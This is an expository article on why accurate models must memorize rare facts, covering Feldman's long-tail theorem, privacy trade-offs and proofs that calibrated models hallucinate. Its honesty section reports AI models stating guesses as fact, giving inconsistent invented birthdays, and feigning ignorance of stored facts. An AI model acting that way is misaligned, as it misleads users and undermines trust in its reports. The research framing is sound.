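# When accurate prediction requires memorizing rare facts, and what that costs in honesty

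## The basic ideas of rarity, memorization and honesty

In machine learning, memorization means retaining particular training examples, as distinct from learning the patterns that many examples share. It matters most for rare information. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues. That text may mention the capital of France many times but a private citizen's birthday perhaps only once. Since 2019, researchers have used proofs and experiments to study whether a model can predict well without storing such rare facts, and how this affects the truth of its answers and the privacy of the people in its data.

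A person's birthday might appear in one local newspaper obituary and nowhere else. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives obituaries as a typical source of dates that occur once in training data. Such a birthday is an arbitrary fact that can't be predicted from the person's name, town or career, so a model can learn it only by seeing it. Training may leave a usable trace of the date in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or the date may be lost. If someone later asks for the date, a model with a trace can give it or withhold it. A model without one can guess, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, or answer "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. On a test that gives credit only for right answers, guessing has the higher expected score.

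### Training, testing and overfitting

Developers fit a model to training data and then measure its error on held-out test data. Generalization is success on the test data, and the generalization gap is the difference between test error and training error. A model that labels every training photograph correctly but only 70% of new ones has a gap of 30 percentage points.

Textbooks long treated a large gap as a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that its predictions elsewhere get worse. Every large dataset contains mislabelled and very unusual examples, and the extra complexity a model needs to fit each of them was thought to cause this problem. The standard remedy was regularization, which penalizes complexity and accepts a few errors on the training data in return for a cleaner pattern. On this view, memorization was a failure of learning. Li, Luo and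 colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, call the equation of memorization with overfitting a traditional assumption that later work has challenged.

Modern neural networks fit the textbook picture badly. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) observes that they typically reach 95 to 100% accuracy on training data, while their test accuracy is often between 50 and 80%. Networks reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even when researchers assign the labels at random. No pattern connects a photograph to a random label, so the networks must have memorized each label. Yet the same kind of training produced the best image classifiers of the time. Feldman's explanation, backed by a theorem, is that a learner facing many rare kinds of example must memorize to come close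 to the best achievable accuracy.

### Three things called memorization

Feldman's theorem concerns the memorization of labels, and he gave that idea a leave-one-out definition. Let A be a training procedure, S a dataset, and (x, y) one example in it, with input x and label y. Then:

mem(A, S, (x, y)) = P(a model from A on S predicts y for x) − P(a model from A on S without (x, y) predicts y for x)

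The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training. Suppose the example is a photograph of a bird seen from below through leaves. If networks trained on it label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained on the rest of the data do so 20% of the time, its score is 0.75. Feldman suggests a fixed cut-off, such as 0.5, above which a label counts as memorized. A plain portrait of a robin might score 0.01, because networks can learn to label it from other photographs of robins. High accuracy on a training example therefore doesn't by itself show that its label was memorized.

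The expected average memorization score over a dataset equals the expected generalization gap. This is because the first probability in the definition averages to the training accuracy, and the second averages to the accuracy on examples left out of training, which is what a test measures. The 30-point gap above therefore corresponds to an average score of 0.30.

Language models can memorize facts and passages of text as well as labels. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates factual memorization from verbatim memorization. To test the first, researchers ask a model questions about something it met only inside documents. To test the second, they give it the start of a training passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word. *FictionalQA* reports that models very often memorize facts without memorizing the text. For example, a model might correctly give a dead person's birthday when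 asked, but be unable to reproduce the death notice that contained it. Research on verbatim memorization has been more closely linked to privacy, as *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but a model can also reveal private facts, such as a home address, in its own words.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the with-and-without comparison for text as counterfactual memorization, which is the average accuracy on a passage among models whose random share of the data included it, minus the average among models whose share did not. Accounting for what a model can produce without the passage can change the result a good deal. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), a model completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions from its training data almost word for word.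 A reference model, used to show how much copying occurs without training on those samples, did so for 1.2%, presumably because much code is formulaic. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced near-verbatim by the first model but not the second, so roughly two thirds of the apparent copying had another explanation. Birthdays are easier to judge because a model that hasn't seen the obituary has only about one chance in 365 of guessing the date, so a correct answer is already good evidence of memorization.

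### How rare items add up

In many collections the frequency of an item falls in proportion to its rank: the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, and the tenth a tenth as often. This is Zipf's law, the best-known power law. Feldman works an example with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 random draws. The formula gives these counts:

| Rank of item | Expected appearances per item | Share of all draws |
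|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 4,387 down to 439 | 26% |
| 11 to 100 | 399 down to 44 | 20% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 43 down to 4.4 | 20% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 4.4 down to 0.44 | 20% |
| 10,001 to 50,000 | 0.44 down to 0.09 | 14% |

The items in the bottom two rows form the long tail. Each accounts for very few of the draws, but together they make up about a third. In this example, about 17% of the draws are singletons, items that appear exactly once, and about 37,000 of the 50,000 items never appear.

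Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, 2026) describe web text as roughly following a power law, in which a few facts recur constantly and most appear rarely. Kalai and Vempala (*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, 2024) point out that in power-law data, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once even as the dataset grows. The added text repeats some of the entities that had appeared only once, but it also introduces new ones.

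Common categories can also contain rare examples. A class such as "bird" may include thousands of photographs but only one of a given species from a given angle. Feldman calls such a group of similar examples a subpopulation, and his long tail consists of subpopulations.

### Estimating what the data leave out

Singletons also make it possible to estimate how much the training data missed. Suppose a dataset holds ten statements about birthdays: four about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three private people. Three of the ten statements are singletons, so the singleton rate, which some papers call the monofact rate, is 30%. This rate is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that the next statement will be about someone the dataset never mentioned. The idea was Alan Turing's, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

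We can see why this works by setting aside each statement in turn and treating it as the next one to arrive. If it is about Einstein or Curie, the other nine include more about the same person, but each of the three private people appears only once. So in three of the ten trials, the next statement is about someone new. An estimate from ten statements is crude, but its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, whatever the underlying distribution, according to results that Kalai and Vempala cite. A sample a hundred times larger makes the error about ten times smaller.

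### Next-word prediction and calibration

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. It adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to each word that actually came next in the training text. Multiplying these next-word probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence, so the model can score existing text. It can also generate new text by drawing words at random according to their probabilities.

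The two uses have different requirements. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. For a phone keyboard, "sandwich" is a sensible suggestion after "tuna". But a program that freely generates sentences of this type will produce mostly false ones, however natural they sound.

A model that predicts well is also calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful, for example by announcing the annual average every morning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If scaling a whole group of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions,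 ordinary optimization should find that easy gain. OpenAI's measurements of its model GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

A calibrated model that doesn't know the date in the obituary, and has not learned to abstain, should spread its probability almost evenly over 365 days, which accurately reflects its uncertainty. But when it generates an answer, it outputs one day, and nothing in the sentence shows that the other 364 were about as likely. Kalai and Vempala turned this observation into a lower bound on how often such models state falsehoods. The bound does not cover every model. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites error-free training text, but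 both are very bad at predicting language.

### What counts as honest

A model can be accurate and still dishonest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and aims to make the listener accept it, and inaccuracy as a false belief. They treat the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief, and check whether the model contradicts that answer in situations that reward a falsehood. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60).

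This definition has a gap for rare facts. If a model's answers to neutral questions are inconsistent, the benchmark records "no belief" and counts no lie. An invented birthday would then not count as a lie, because the model had no belief to contradict. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has the same difficulty, since it treats honesty as undefined in practice where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. Anthropic's published guidance for its model Claude is stricter. Claude should assert only what it believes, acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

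The broader standard of honesty suits this subject better. An answer is honest here if its content and expressed confidence match the information the model has. By this standard, an answer can be honest but wrong, and a correct guess is dishonest if the model presents it as established fact. Calling an answer dishonest in this sense is a weaker charge than calling it a lie, because it doesn't require intent to deceive.

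If the obituary misprinted the date and the model learned the misprint, it gives the same wrong date every time, which is a plain error. A guess stated as knowledge can change when the question is repeated. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Some researchers reserve the word confabulation for this pattern. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as answering without enough knowledge, so that the answers are arbitrary or change between tries.

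A confident claim is more serious when there are detectable signs that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that the perplexity of a model of classical Chinese was 2.39 times as high on invented historical events as on real ones. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The model's wording did not reflect this difference. It even hedged more on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't, because hedging is a rhetorical convention in classical texts.

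Researchers disagree about how much these signs reveal. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness, and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its title question "Mostly Not". If the signs track recall, they might still help detect a birthday the model made up because it never stored the real one, but they would be little help in detecting a misprint it had memorized well.

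### Three possible costs

The first harm is hallucination, a plausible falsehood presented as fact, which hurts whoever relies on the answer. Storing more facts reduces hallucination but raises the risk of leakage, in which a model reveals private details from its training data. Leakage can happen even when the model doesn't repeat a record, because membership inference attacks, described by Li and colleagues, reveal whether a particular record was in the training data.

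An obvious defence against leakage is to make the model say it does not know, but this can create a third problem, feigned ignorance. *Refusal Steering* (2025) defines this as pretending not to know well-established facts in order to avoid a topic. A model can also feign ignorance of an obscure fact it has stored. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from trained models, lists stock replies such as "That hasn't been included in my training data", which is false if the fact was in the data. Anthropic's guidance offers a workable rule that Claude may decline to share information but should not actively deceive anyone about it.

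Feigned ignorance is hard to prove from the outside, though. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model admitted ignorance when asked a question directly, but invented a detailed answer when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the model claimed ignorance when that opening was added, while a retrained version answered correctly with either wording. A false "I don't know" may therefore come from how the question is phrased rather than from concealment.

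## Proofs that ignoring rare examples costs accuracy

Feldman's theorem quantifies how much each rare training example that a learner fails to fit adds to its error. The result applies to any learning method, because the proof compares a method's error with the lowest error that any method could reach from the same data. Later proofs extend the argument from single labels to whole records.

### A model of rare questions

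The proof uses a simple model with N possible questions, each with one right answer from a fixed list. The questions are unrelated, so a learner can't work out the answer to one from the answers to others. For example, each question might ask for a different person's birthday, with 365 days as the possible answers.

Some questions come up far more often than others. The learner may know the general shape of the frequencies, for instance that they follow Zipf's law, but not which question has which frequency. Feldman models this by drawing each question's frequency at random from a list of possible frequencies, called the prior, and then rescaling the results so they add up to 1. A separate random process sets the answers. It can include patterns, but the interesting case is when the other answers reveal little about a new one. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help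 predict another person's.

The learner is given n random questions with their answers, then tested on one more random question. Its error is the chance of a wrong answer, averaged over all these random choices. The optimum is the lowest error any algorithm could reach from the same n examples. It is often well above zero, because no algorithm can reliably answer arbitrary questions that were not among the examples.

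### The price of a missed singleton

In its simplest form, the theorem is:

expected error ≥ optimum + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

The singletons here are questions, and the model gets one wrong if it doesn't return the answer it saw in training. The price τ₁ (tau-one) is:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

E is an average over the possible frequencies α of a question. The term α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a question with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws, so the fraction is an average of α weighted by that chance. τ₁ is therefore the expected frequency of a question that has appeared once, which is also the chance that the test will ask that question.

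Total error is a sum over all questions, where each term is the chance that the question appears on the test times the chance that the model gets it wrong. Frequencies and answers are independent in this model, so the two factors stay separate even given the training data. The best algorithm repeats the answer it saw for any question in the training data, which produces no error, and gives the most likely answer to any other question. An algorithm that gives a different answer to a singleton adds τ₁ to its error, and it cannot offset that by doing better on other questions.

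The full theorem adds similar terms for questions that appeared twice, three times and so on, with more weight on questions that appeared more often. It holds for each dataset as well as on average. The best algorithm in this model fits every training example, and it can do so without using the prior.

### Useful rare cases and useless ones

Many singletons are not worth storing. Feldman distinguishes atypical cases, whose frequency is around 1/n, from outliers, which are so rare that they will almost certainly never appear again. But the two look the same when each has been seen only once.

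In one of Feldman's examples, half of all draws go to n/2 atypical questions, each with frequency 1/n, and the other half go to n²/2 outliers, each with frequency 1/n². With n = 10,000, there are 5,000 atypical questions and 50 million outliers. Each atypical question has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in the training data, so about 1,840 atypical questions and about 5,000 outliers are singletons, meaning they appear only once. A given singleton is therefore atypical with probability 1,840/6,840, or 27%, and the expected gain from storing it is 0.27/n.

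A learner given the frequencies could skip all 5,000 outliers and lose at most 1/n in accuracy, a hundredth of a percentage point. Without the frequencies, it has no way to choose which singletons to skip. If it gets 5,000 singletons wrong, half of its dataset, its error rises by 5,000 × 0.27/10,000, or about 13 percentage points, which agrees with the figure in Feldman's paper. The useless examples end up in the model because the learner can't keep the useful ones without them.

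Using standard tools for predicting overfitting would lead to the opposite choice in this example, which is to fit no singletons at all. A guarantee that does not use the prior has to hold even if every singleton is an outlier, and in that case fitting them does not improve accuracy.

The result depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least about 1/(5n) times the share of the data whose frequency lies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. Frequencies that follow Zipf's law have no gap around 1/n. If there were a wide enough gap, with everything either much more common or much rarer, ignoring singletons would barely reduce accuracy, however many there were.

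### The Zipf example in numbers

Consider again 50,000 possible items with Zipf frequencies and 50,000 draws. Here τ₁ comes to about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the draws are singletons. Suppose there are ten equally common answers, and a learner ignores every singleton and guesses. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Number of singletons: 0.17 × 50,000 = 8,500
- Price of each one missed: 0.47/50,000 = 0.0000094
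- Cost of missing all of them: 8,500 × 0.0000094 = 0.080
- Cost when one guess in ten is right by luck: 0.080 × 0.9 = 0.072

Feldman reports the result, about 7 points, without showing the last step, but the paper's value for two possible answers confirms that step. A guess between two answers is wrong half the time, which gives 0.080 × 0.5 = 0.040, matching the 4 points Feldman reports.

The optimal error fits the same reasoning. By the Good–Turing estimate, a 17% singleton rate means that about 17% of test questions will be new to every learner. Guessing on those gives an error of 15% with ten possible answers and 8.5% with two, and both match the paper. Ignoring singletons raises the ten-answer error from about 15% to about 22%. With 365 possible birthdays, a guess is almost never right, so the optimal error is about 17% and ignoring singletons adds close to the full 8 points.

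Most of this cost comes from a minority of the singletons. The same formulas give the following breakdown:

| Expected appearances of the item in 50,000 draws | Share of singletons | Share of the cost of ignoring singletons |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 71% | 34% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 26% | 51% |
| Over 2 | 3% | 15% |

About 70% of singletons come from items that a new sample of the same size would probably miss. These singletons still account for a third of the accuracy lost by ignoring singletons, because there are so many of them.

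### Wrong labels

The results so far assume that every training label is correct. Feldman's extension to noisy labels replaces the penalty τ₁ with κτ₁, where κ, the margin of confidence, is the probability that the label in the data is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. Suppose an annotator replaces 20% of labels with a random choice among ten classes. The observed label is then right 82% of the time and each alternative is right 2% of the time, so κ is 0.8. The accuracy lost by ignoring singletons falls from about 7.2 points to 5.8.

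The learner should therefore fit even mislabeled singletons, because it can't tell which ones are mislabeled, and the observed label is still its best guess. This doesn't apply to common cases. If one robin in a thousand is labeled "plane", the learner can detect the mistake from the other 999, and fitting the wrong label can do harm. The obituary with a misprinted birthday is a singleton, so a near-optimal learner has nothing to check the date against and stores the misprint.

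### From repeated questions to similar ones

In the bare model, a stored answer helps only when the same question comes up again. This assumption fits arbitrary facts, since the birth date in an obituary only answers questions about that person's birthday.

Photographs are different because the exact same picture almost never recurs. A programmer could alter a classifier to mislabel every training photograph without reducing its accuracy on new ones. Fitting the training data therefore matters only if the label of one photograph affects predictions on others like it. Feldman lets each item in the model stand for a subpopulation and assumes a link, called coupling, between predictions on its members. An algorithm has coupling strength λ if the distributions of its predictions on a training example and on a new member of the same subpopulation differ by at most 1 − λ. Each missed singleton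 then adds λτ₁ to the error.

When the subpopulations are well separated, λ equals 1 for a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the closest training example. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers when the data have many dimensions and the subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. The argument extends to deep networks only by analogy, because their last layer behaves somewhat like both methods. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the prediction by retraining image classifiers without selected examples.

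Memorizing rare examples can also help a model predict new combinations of their features. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a linear model in which each example contains a few features and the output is a weighted sum of them. They prove that a model that fits its training data can predict well on a test example that combines several features, even if each feature appeared only once in training and they never appeared together. The error on such an example is at most σ²t, where t is the number of rare features and σ² is the variance of the noise in the training outputs.

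In their experiments, neural networks had to add up the values of three images, some of which showed characters that occurred only once in the training data. Networks that processed each image separately could handle test cases with two such characters if they had memorized the training data. Networks did much worse if a strong penalty on large weights had stopped them from memorizing, or if they took in all three images as one input. By analogy, a language model that has stored two people's birthdays from separate obituaries could work out which comes earlier in the year, even if no document compared them. A stored fact can therefore help answer more questions than those that ask for it directly.

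### Tasks that require storing whole records

A birthday takes only about 8.5 bits to store, but language models also retain much longer strings, such as addresses and phone numbers. Feldman's theorem doesn't explain why. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) prove that accuracy on some tasks requires retaining long strings too. If a learner receives n examples of d bits each and its accuracy is within a small constant of the optimum, its model must contain on the order of nd bits of information about those examples, which is a constant fraction of everything it received.

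Their measure excludes useful general knowledge. It counts only what the model would reveal about the sample to an observer who already knows exactly how the data arise but hasn't seen this particular sample. This observer already knows the general patterns in the model, so whatever the model still reveals is specific to the sample, such as noise and accidental detail. By the theorem, this information amounts to nd bits.

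One of their tasks uses groups of random bit strings. Each group has a hidden template that fixes the bits at a few positions. The members of the group share those bits and have coin flips everywhere else, and the learner must name the group a new string belongs to. (The set of strings that match a template is a subcube of the cube of all possible strings.)

An example illustrates why the learner has to keep nearly all of its training data. Suppose each string has 10,000 bits, each group's template fixes 500 of them, and there are 1,000 groups with one training example each. Two strings from the same group agree on the 500 fixed positions and about half of the other 9,500, for a total of about 5,250. Two strings from different groups agree on about 5,000, give or take 50. A learner that stores every example in full can find the right group by counting matches.

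A learner that knew the templates would need only about 20 fixed positions per group, because a string from another group would match all 20 by chance only about once in a million tries. But the learner can't tell from a single example which bits the template fixed. If it keeps 1,000 positions at random, the right group matches at about 525 of them and each wrong group at about 500, give or take 16. Dozens of the 999 wrong groups would then reach 525 by chance. The learner therefore needs the whole string, although 95% of it is irrelevant to the task.

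Their second task is closer to language modelling. Each group has a hidden reference string of random bits. A training example consists of the group's name, an opening stretch of the string of random length, and the bit that comes next. Noise may flip some of the bits. At test time, the learner is given a group's name and another opening stretch, and must predict the next bit. Since this stretch may end at any point, a learner with one example of a group needs every bit of it. In the noiseless version with a single group, a near-optimal learner must retain nearly (d + 1)/2 bits, the average length of the example. With noise, the learner also stores the flipped bits, because it can't tell them from the true ones with only a single copy.

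Brown and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for this task, as a learner approaches the optimum, its model must contain almost all the information in a large subset of its training examples, so it can't store much less without losing accuracy. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could extract this information in practice. The researchers partly address this by training logistic regression and neural network classifiers on synthetic data from the template task and attacking them using only their outputs. The attacks recovered over 97% of the bits of the singletons on average.

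### How more examples reduce the burden

These results depend on having few examples per group. When 1,000 examples fall at random into 1,000 equally common groups, about 37% of the examples are alone in their group. With several times as many examples, hardly any are alone, and the bound of Brown and colleagues becomes weak. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) analyzes the cases in between.

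They reduce the problem to deciding, after seeing n members of a cluster, whether a new point comes from that cluster or from background noise. To classify a new member correctly, the model must contain some information about it, and that information can come only from the training examples. If training examples and new members are only weakly correlated, just a small fraction ρ of the information the model stores about the training examples is also information about new members. The model must then store on the order of 1/ρ bits to get one useful bit. They use "excess memorization" for the stored information that is not about the cluster as a whole.

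How fast the excess falls depends on the task. For clusters with a bell-shaped spread around a centre, it is about d/n for n examples, so it is a tenth as large with ten examples as with one. Each coordinate carries only a faint signal, which averaging strengthens slowly. For the template task, the excess falls as d/4ⁿ, so each extra example divides it by four. Two strings differ in about half of the random positions, so comparing them exposes those positions at once. While n stays within certain limits, simple algorithms come close to the lower bound in both cases, so these figures are nearly exact.

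An accurate model may still have to store a lot of information about a dataset that has no singletons. Suppose there are k equally common clusters and about k log k examples, so that most clusters have around log k members. If the clusters are bell-shaped, the model must store about d/log k bits for each, or kd/log k in total. Up to logarithmic factors, that is the size of the whole dataset. Mentioning every fact a few times instead of once would therefore reduce the need to memorize but not eliminate it.

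### Why privacy and compression hurt rare groups most

Any technique that limits memorization necessarily causes these losses in accuracy. Compression limits memorization because a smaller model can hold less information. Differential privacy does so by limiting how much any one training record can affect the output. With parameter ε, changing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ.

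With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, one record can raise the chance of guessing a birthday correctly from 1 in 365 to at most 2.7 in 365, or 0.7%. The limit rises quickly with repetition, because ℓ records together can raise the chance by a factor of up to e^(ℓε). It is 2% for two records, 5.5% for three and 41% for five. With six or more, the formula sets no limit. A model trained under strict privacy therefore can't learn a birthday from one obituary, but it could still learn Einstein's, which appears in many records.

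Feldman calculates how much such limits reduce accuracy for different groups. The examples below use ten classes, frequencies that follow Zipf's law, and a maximum memorization score of 0.5 for any label. Differential privacy with ε of about 1.8 reduces accuracy by the same amount.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Optimum error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
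| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If the first two rows were combined into one dataset, they would form a majority group with 50,000 examples and a minority group with 10,000. The two groups are equally varied and subject to the same limit, but the minority would lose more than twice as much accuracy. A group can also lose more accuracy than another of the same size if it is more varied, as in the third row. Feldman suggests that developers could balance these losses by using different privacy settings for different groups, if the gain in accuracy justifies the added risk.

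Average accuracy can almost completely hide a loss of accuracy on rare examples. In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) consider data with a few large subpopulations and very many tiny ones. Their result covers any private learner with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that makes no mistakes on subpopulations it has seen more than once. They prove that for every such learner, there are data on which its overall error is below 2.5% but its error on the small subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. Overall error stays low because the small subpopulations together make up little of the data.

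The theorem shows that such data exist, but not that every dataset is like this. Real collections do have the same general shape, though. When Sanyal and colleagues divided the 160,000 training photographs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, by 40 yes-or-no attributes, they found a long tail of groups with a single photograph each. *How unfair is private learning?* also proves that, under very strict privacy, a learner can treat the groups equally if it gives up overall accuracy.

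DP-SGD, the usual method for private training, limits the influence of each example on every update to the model and then adds random noise. According to *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), both steps suppress the learning of class-specific features, and accuracy falls most on long-tailed data.

This result raises a privacy problem because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a successful learner has to memorize the details most likely to be sensitive, namely unique records from small groups, with all their peculiarities.

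### What the proofs assume

Feldman's case for memorization and the proofs of Brown and colleagues both assume that rare cases can't be predicted from the rest of the data. Feldman's formula implies that if other examples let the learner predict a singleton's label with 90% confidence, it needs to memorize only enough to cover the remaining 10%, and the 8-point loss of accuracy in the Zipf example shrinks to 0.8 points. Birthdays fit this assumption almost perfectly, but photographs less so, because an unfamiliar bird still looks like a bird. Even when a pattern exists, the learner has to memorize if finding the pattern would take too much computation.

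Brown and colleagues concede that assuming independent groups is a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant detail that the learner can't separate.

That last condition is the most open to challenge. In Feldman's model, nothing about a singleton indicates how common it is, but real text often contains clues. For example, a death notice in a local paper and a profile in a national magazine suggest different levels of fame, even if each person appears only once. A learner that could detect such clues could use them to choose which facts to skip.

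Li and colleagues raise a related objection, arguing that existing frameworks treat valid but unusual examples and plain errors alike, even though the two affect fairness and privacy very differently. They describe tests that might separate errors from unusual examples, such as checking how much predictions on an example vary from one trained model to another. To the extent that such tests work on singletons, a near-optimal learner could ignore some of the errors. The theorem gives the accuracy that a learner with no such test loses by ignoring rare examples.

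The results also average over many possible learning problems, weighted by a prior. For any single problem, an algorithm with the right answers built in could predict accurately without storing anything about its training data. Averaging rules this out, because the same algorithm would fail on most other problems. Feldman's model lets the algorithm be designed with more knowledge of the data than real developers have, which makes the learner's task easier.

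The theorem makes three further assumptions that matter for language models. The first is that test questions cover topics in the same proportions as the training data. The public may ask about private citizens much less often than web pages mention them, in which case forgetting them would reduce accuracy less. The second is that the model must answer from what it has stored. If it could search a database of obituaries, it could forget a birthday without losing accuracy. The third is that every question requires an answer, so "I don't know" counts as an error just as a wrong date does. The theorem shows that a learner that ignores rare facts will be less accurate, but it does not show whether that learner will be less honest.

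Feldman and colleagues give a reason to expect the results to apply to language models despite these gaps. A language model is also a classifier, because it picks the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed list. It represents similar passages as nearby points, which form clusters, many of them rare. This is an argument by analogy, and no one has proved that real text behaves like the clusters in the theorems.

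### Harmless and necessary memorization

Other theories, known as benign overfitting or harmless interpolation, do not rely on rare cases to explain why networks that fit noise succeed. In these theories, a model with very many adjustable parameters can pass through every noisy training point and still predict well between them. *ResMem* (2023) distinguishes theory showing that memorization can be sufficient for generalization from work showing that it may be necessary.

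If fitting noise is merely harmless, a developer can prevent it without losing accuracy. Feldman notes that for the problems in this literature, some methods that don't fit the training data exactly do at least as well as those that do. Harmlessness therefore can't explain why the best image classifiers of the time all fitted their training data almost perfectly. The long tail of rare examples can explain this, and it also implies that preventing memorization should lower accuracy on those examples. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an image model that could not memorize failed on classes with fewer than about 80 training images.

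Memorization can be necessary even without a long tail. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) study linear regression with more parameters than examples and no subpopulations in the data. They prove that a good model must fit its training targets much more closely than the noise in them would suggest. When the noise is small and has variance σ², the average squared error on the training data has to be on the order of σ⁴. Above a threshold of this order, prediction error eventually grows in proportion to the training error. With twice as many parameters as examples and a variance of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0002, or 2% of the noise variance. The best method stops slightly short of an exact fit.

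Cheng and colleagues define memorization by training error alone, so their result doesn't show whether a model retains personal details. A different definition can reverse the conclusion. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) counts a learner as memorizing if an adversary who sees the finished model can pick out its training examples from a larger list. The paper shows that randomly projecting and compressing the model gives a learner that doesn't memorize in this sense and has comparable generalization error. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) concludes that memorization depends heavily on the definition and on how the model is represented.

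Birthdays are arbitrary facts, so any near-optimal model of them gives the right date for people in its training data and does no better than chance on everyone else. Anyone who knows the true dates can work out from the model's answers who was in the data.

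## Proofs that a calibrated model states falsehoods about facts it never saw

People sometimes ask a model about birthdays that were never in its training data. Feldman's theorem counts an invented date and an honest "I don't know" as the same error. Other proofs distinguish the two and show that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies in its source, must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at roughly the singleton rate, however well it has memorized everything else.

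### The bound of Kalai and Vempala

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that generates statements without a prompt. Its training documents are independent random draws from a fixed source. Each makes at most one arbitrary statement, such as who ate what for lunch and where, and all the statements are true. With probability at least 1 − q, any training method then produces a model for which:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3R/q − √(6 ln(6/q)/n)

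The hallucination rate is the share of generated statements that are false, n is the number of documents, and R is the ratio of true to false statements among all plausible statements of this kind. At 99% confidence (q = 0.01), the last two terms are 300R and about 6.2/√n. With a million documents, the final term is 0.6 percentage points. If a lunch could be any of 1,000 dishes at any of 1,000 restaurants, only one in a million possible statements about a given meal would be true, and 300R would be 0.03 points. If half of all posts about such lunches were singletons, as Kalai and Vempala imagine, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes.

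Miscalibration is calculated over groups of statements, each containing all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model generates a statement from each group and how often the source does. In the example of ten birthday statements about Einstein, Curie and three private people, a model that only repeats those statements never mentions anyone new, but about 30% of the source's next statements will. The model's miscalibration is therefore at least about 30%. Subtracting this from the 30% singleton rate leaves a lower bound of about zero or less, so the bound allows for a model that never errs.

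Kalai and Vempala measure calibration on statements because a model can be calibrated on words and still rarely hallucinate. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word, but they mostly produced gibberish, which is seldom plausible enough to count as hallucination.

### Why the new statements are false

The Good–Turing estimate implies that the source's next statement is new with a probability close to the singleton rate, the fraction of training statements that appear exactly once. A calibrated model must generate new statements about as often as the source does. The source's new statements are all true, but nearly all of the model's are false because the training data don't show which unseen statements are true, and false ones far outnumber true ones.

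The argument assumes sparsity, which means that R is small. It also assumes regularity, which means that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. Each unseen statement is then true with probability at most about R, so the model can't do better by favouring some over others. Real facts are less regular, since knowing where someone had lunch on Tuesday rules out every other restaurant. Kalai and Vempala prove a second version that allows the most likely unseen statement to be up to r times as likely as the average one, which changes the term 3R/q to 3rR/q.

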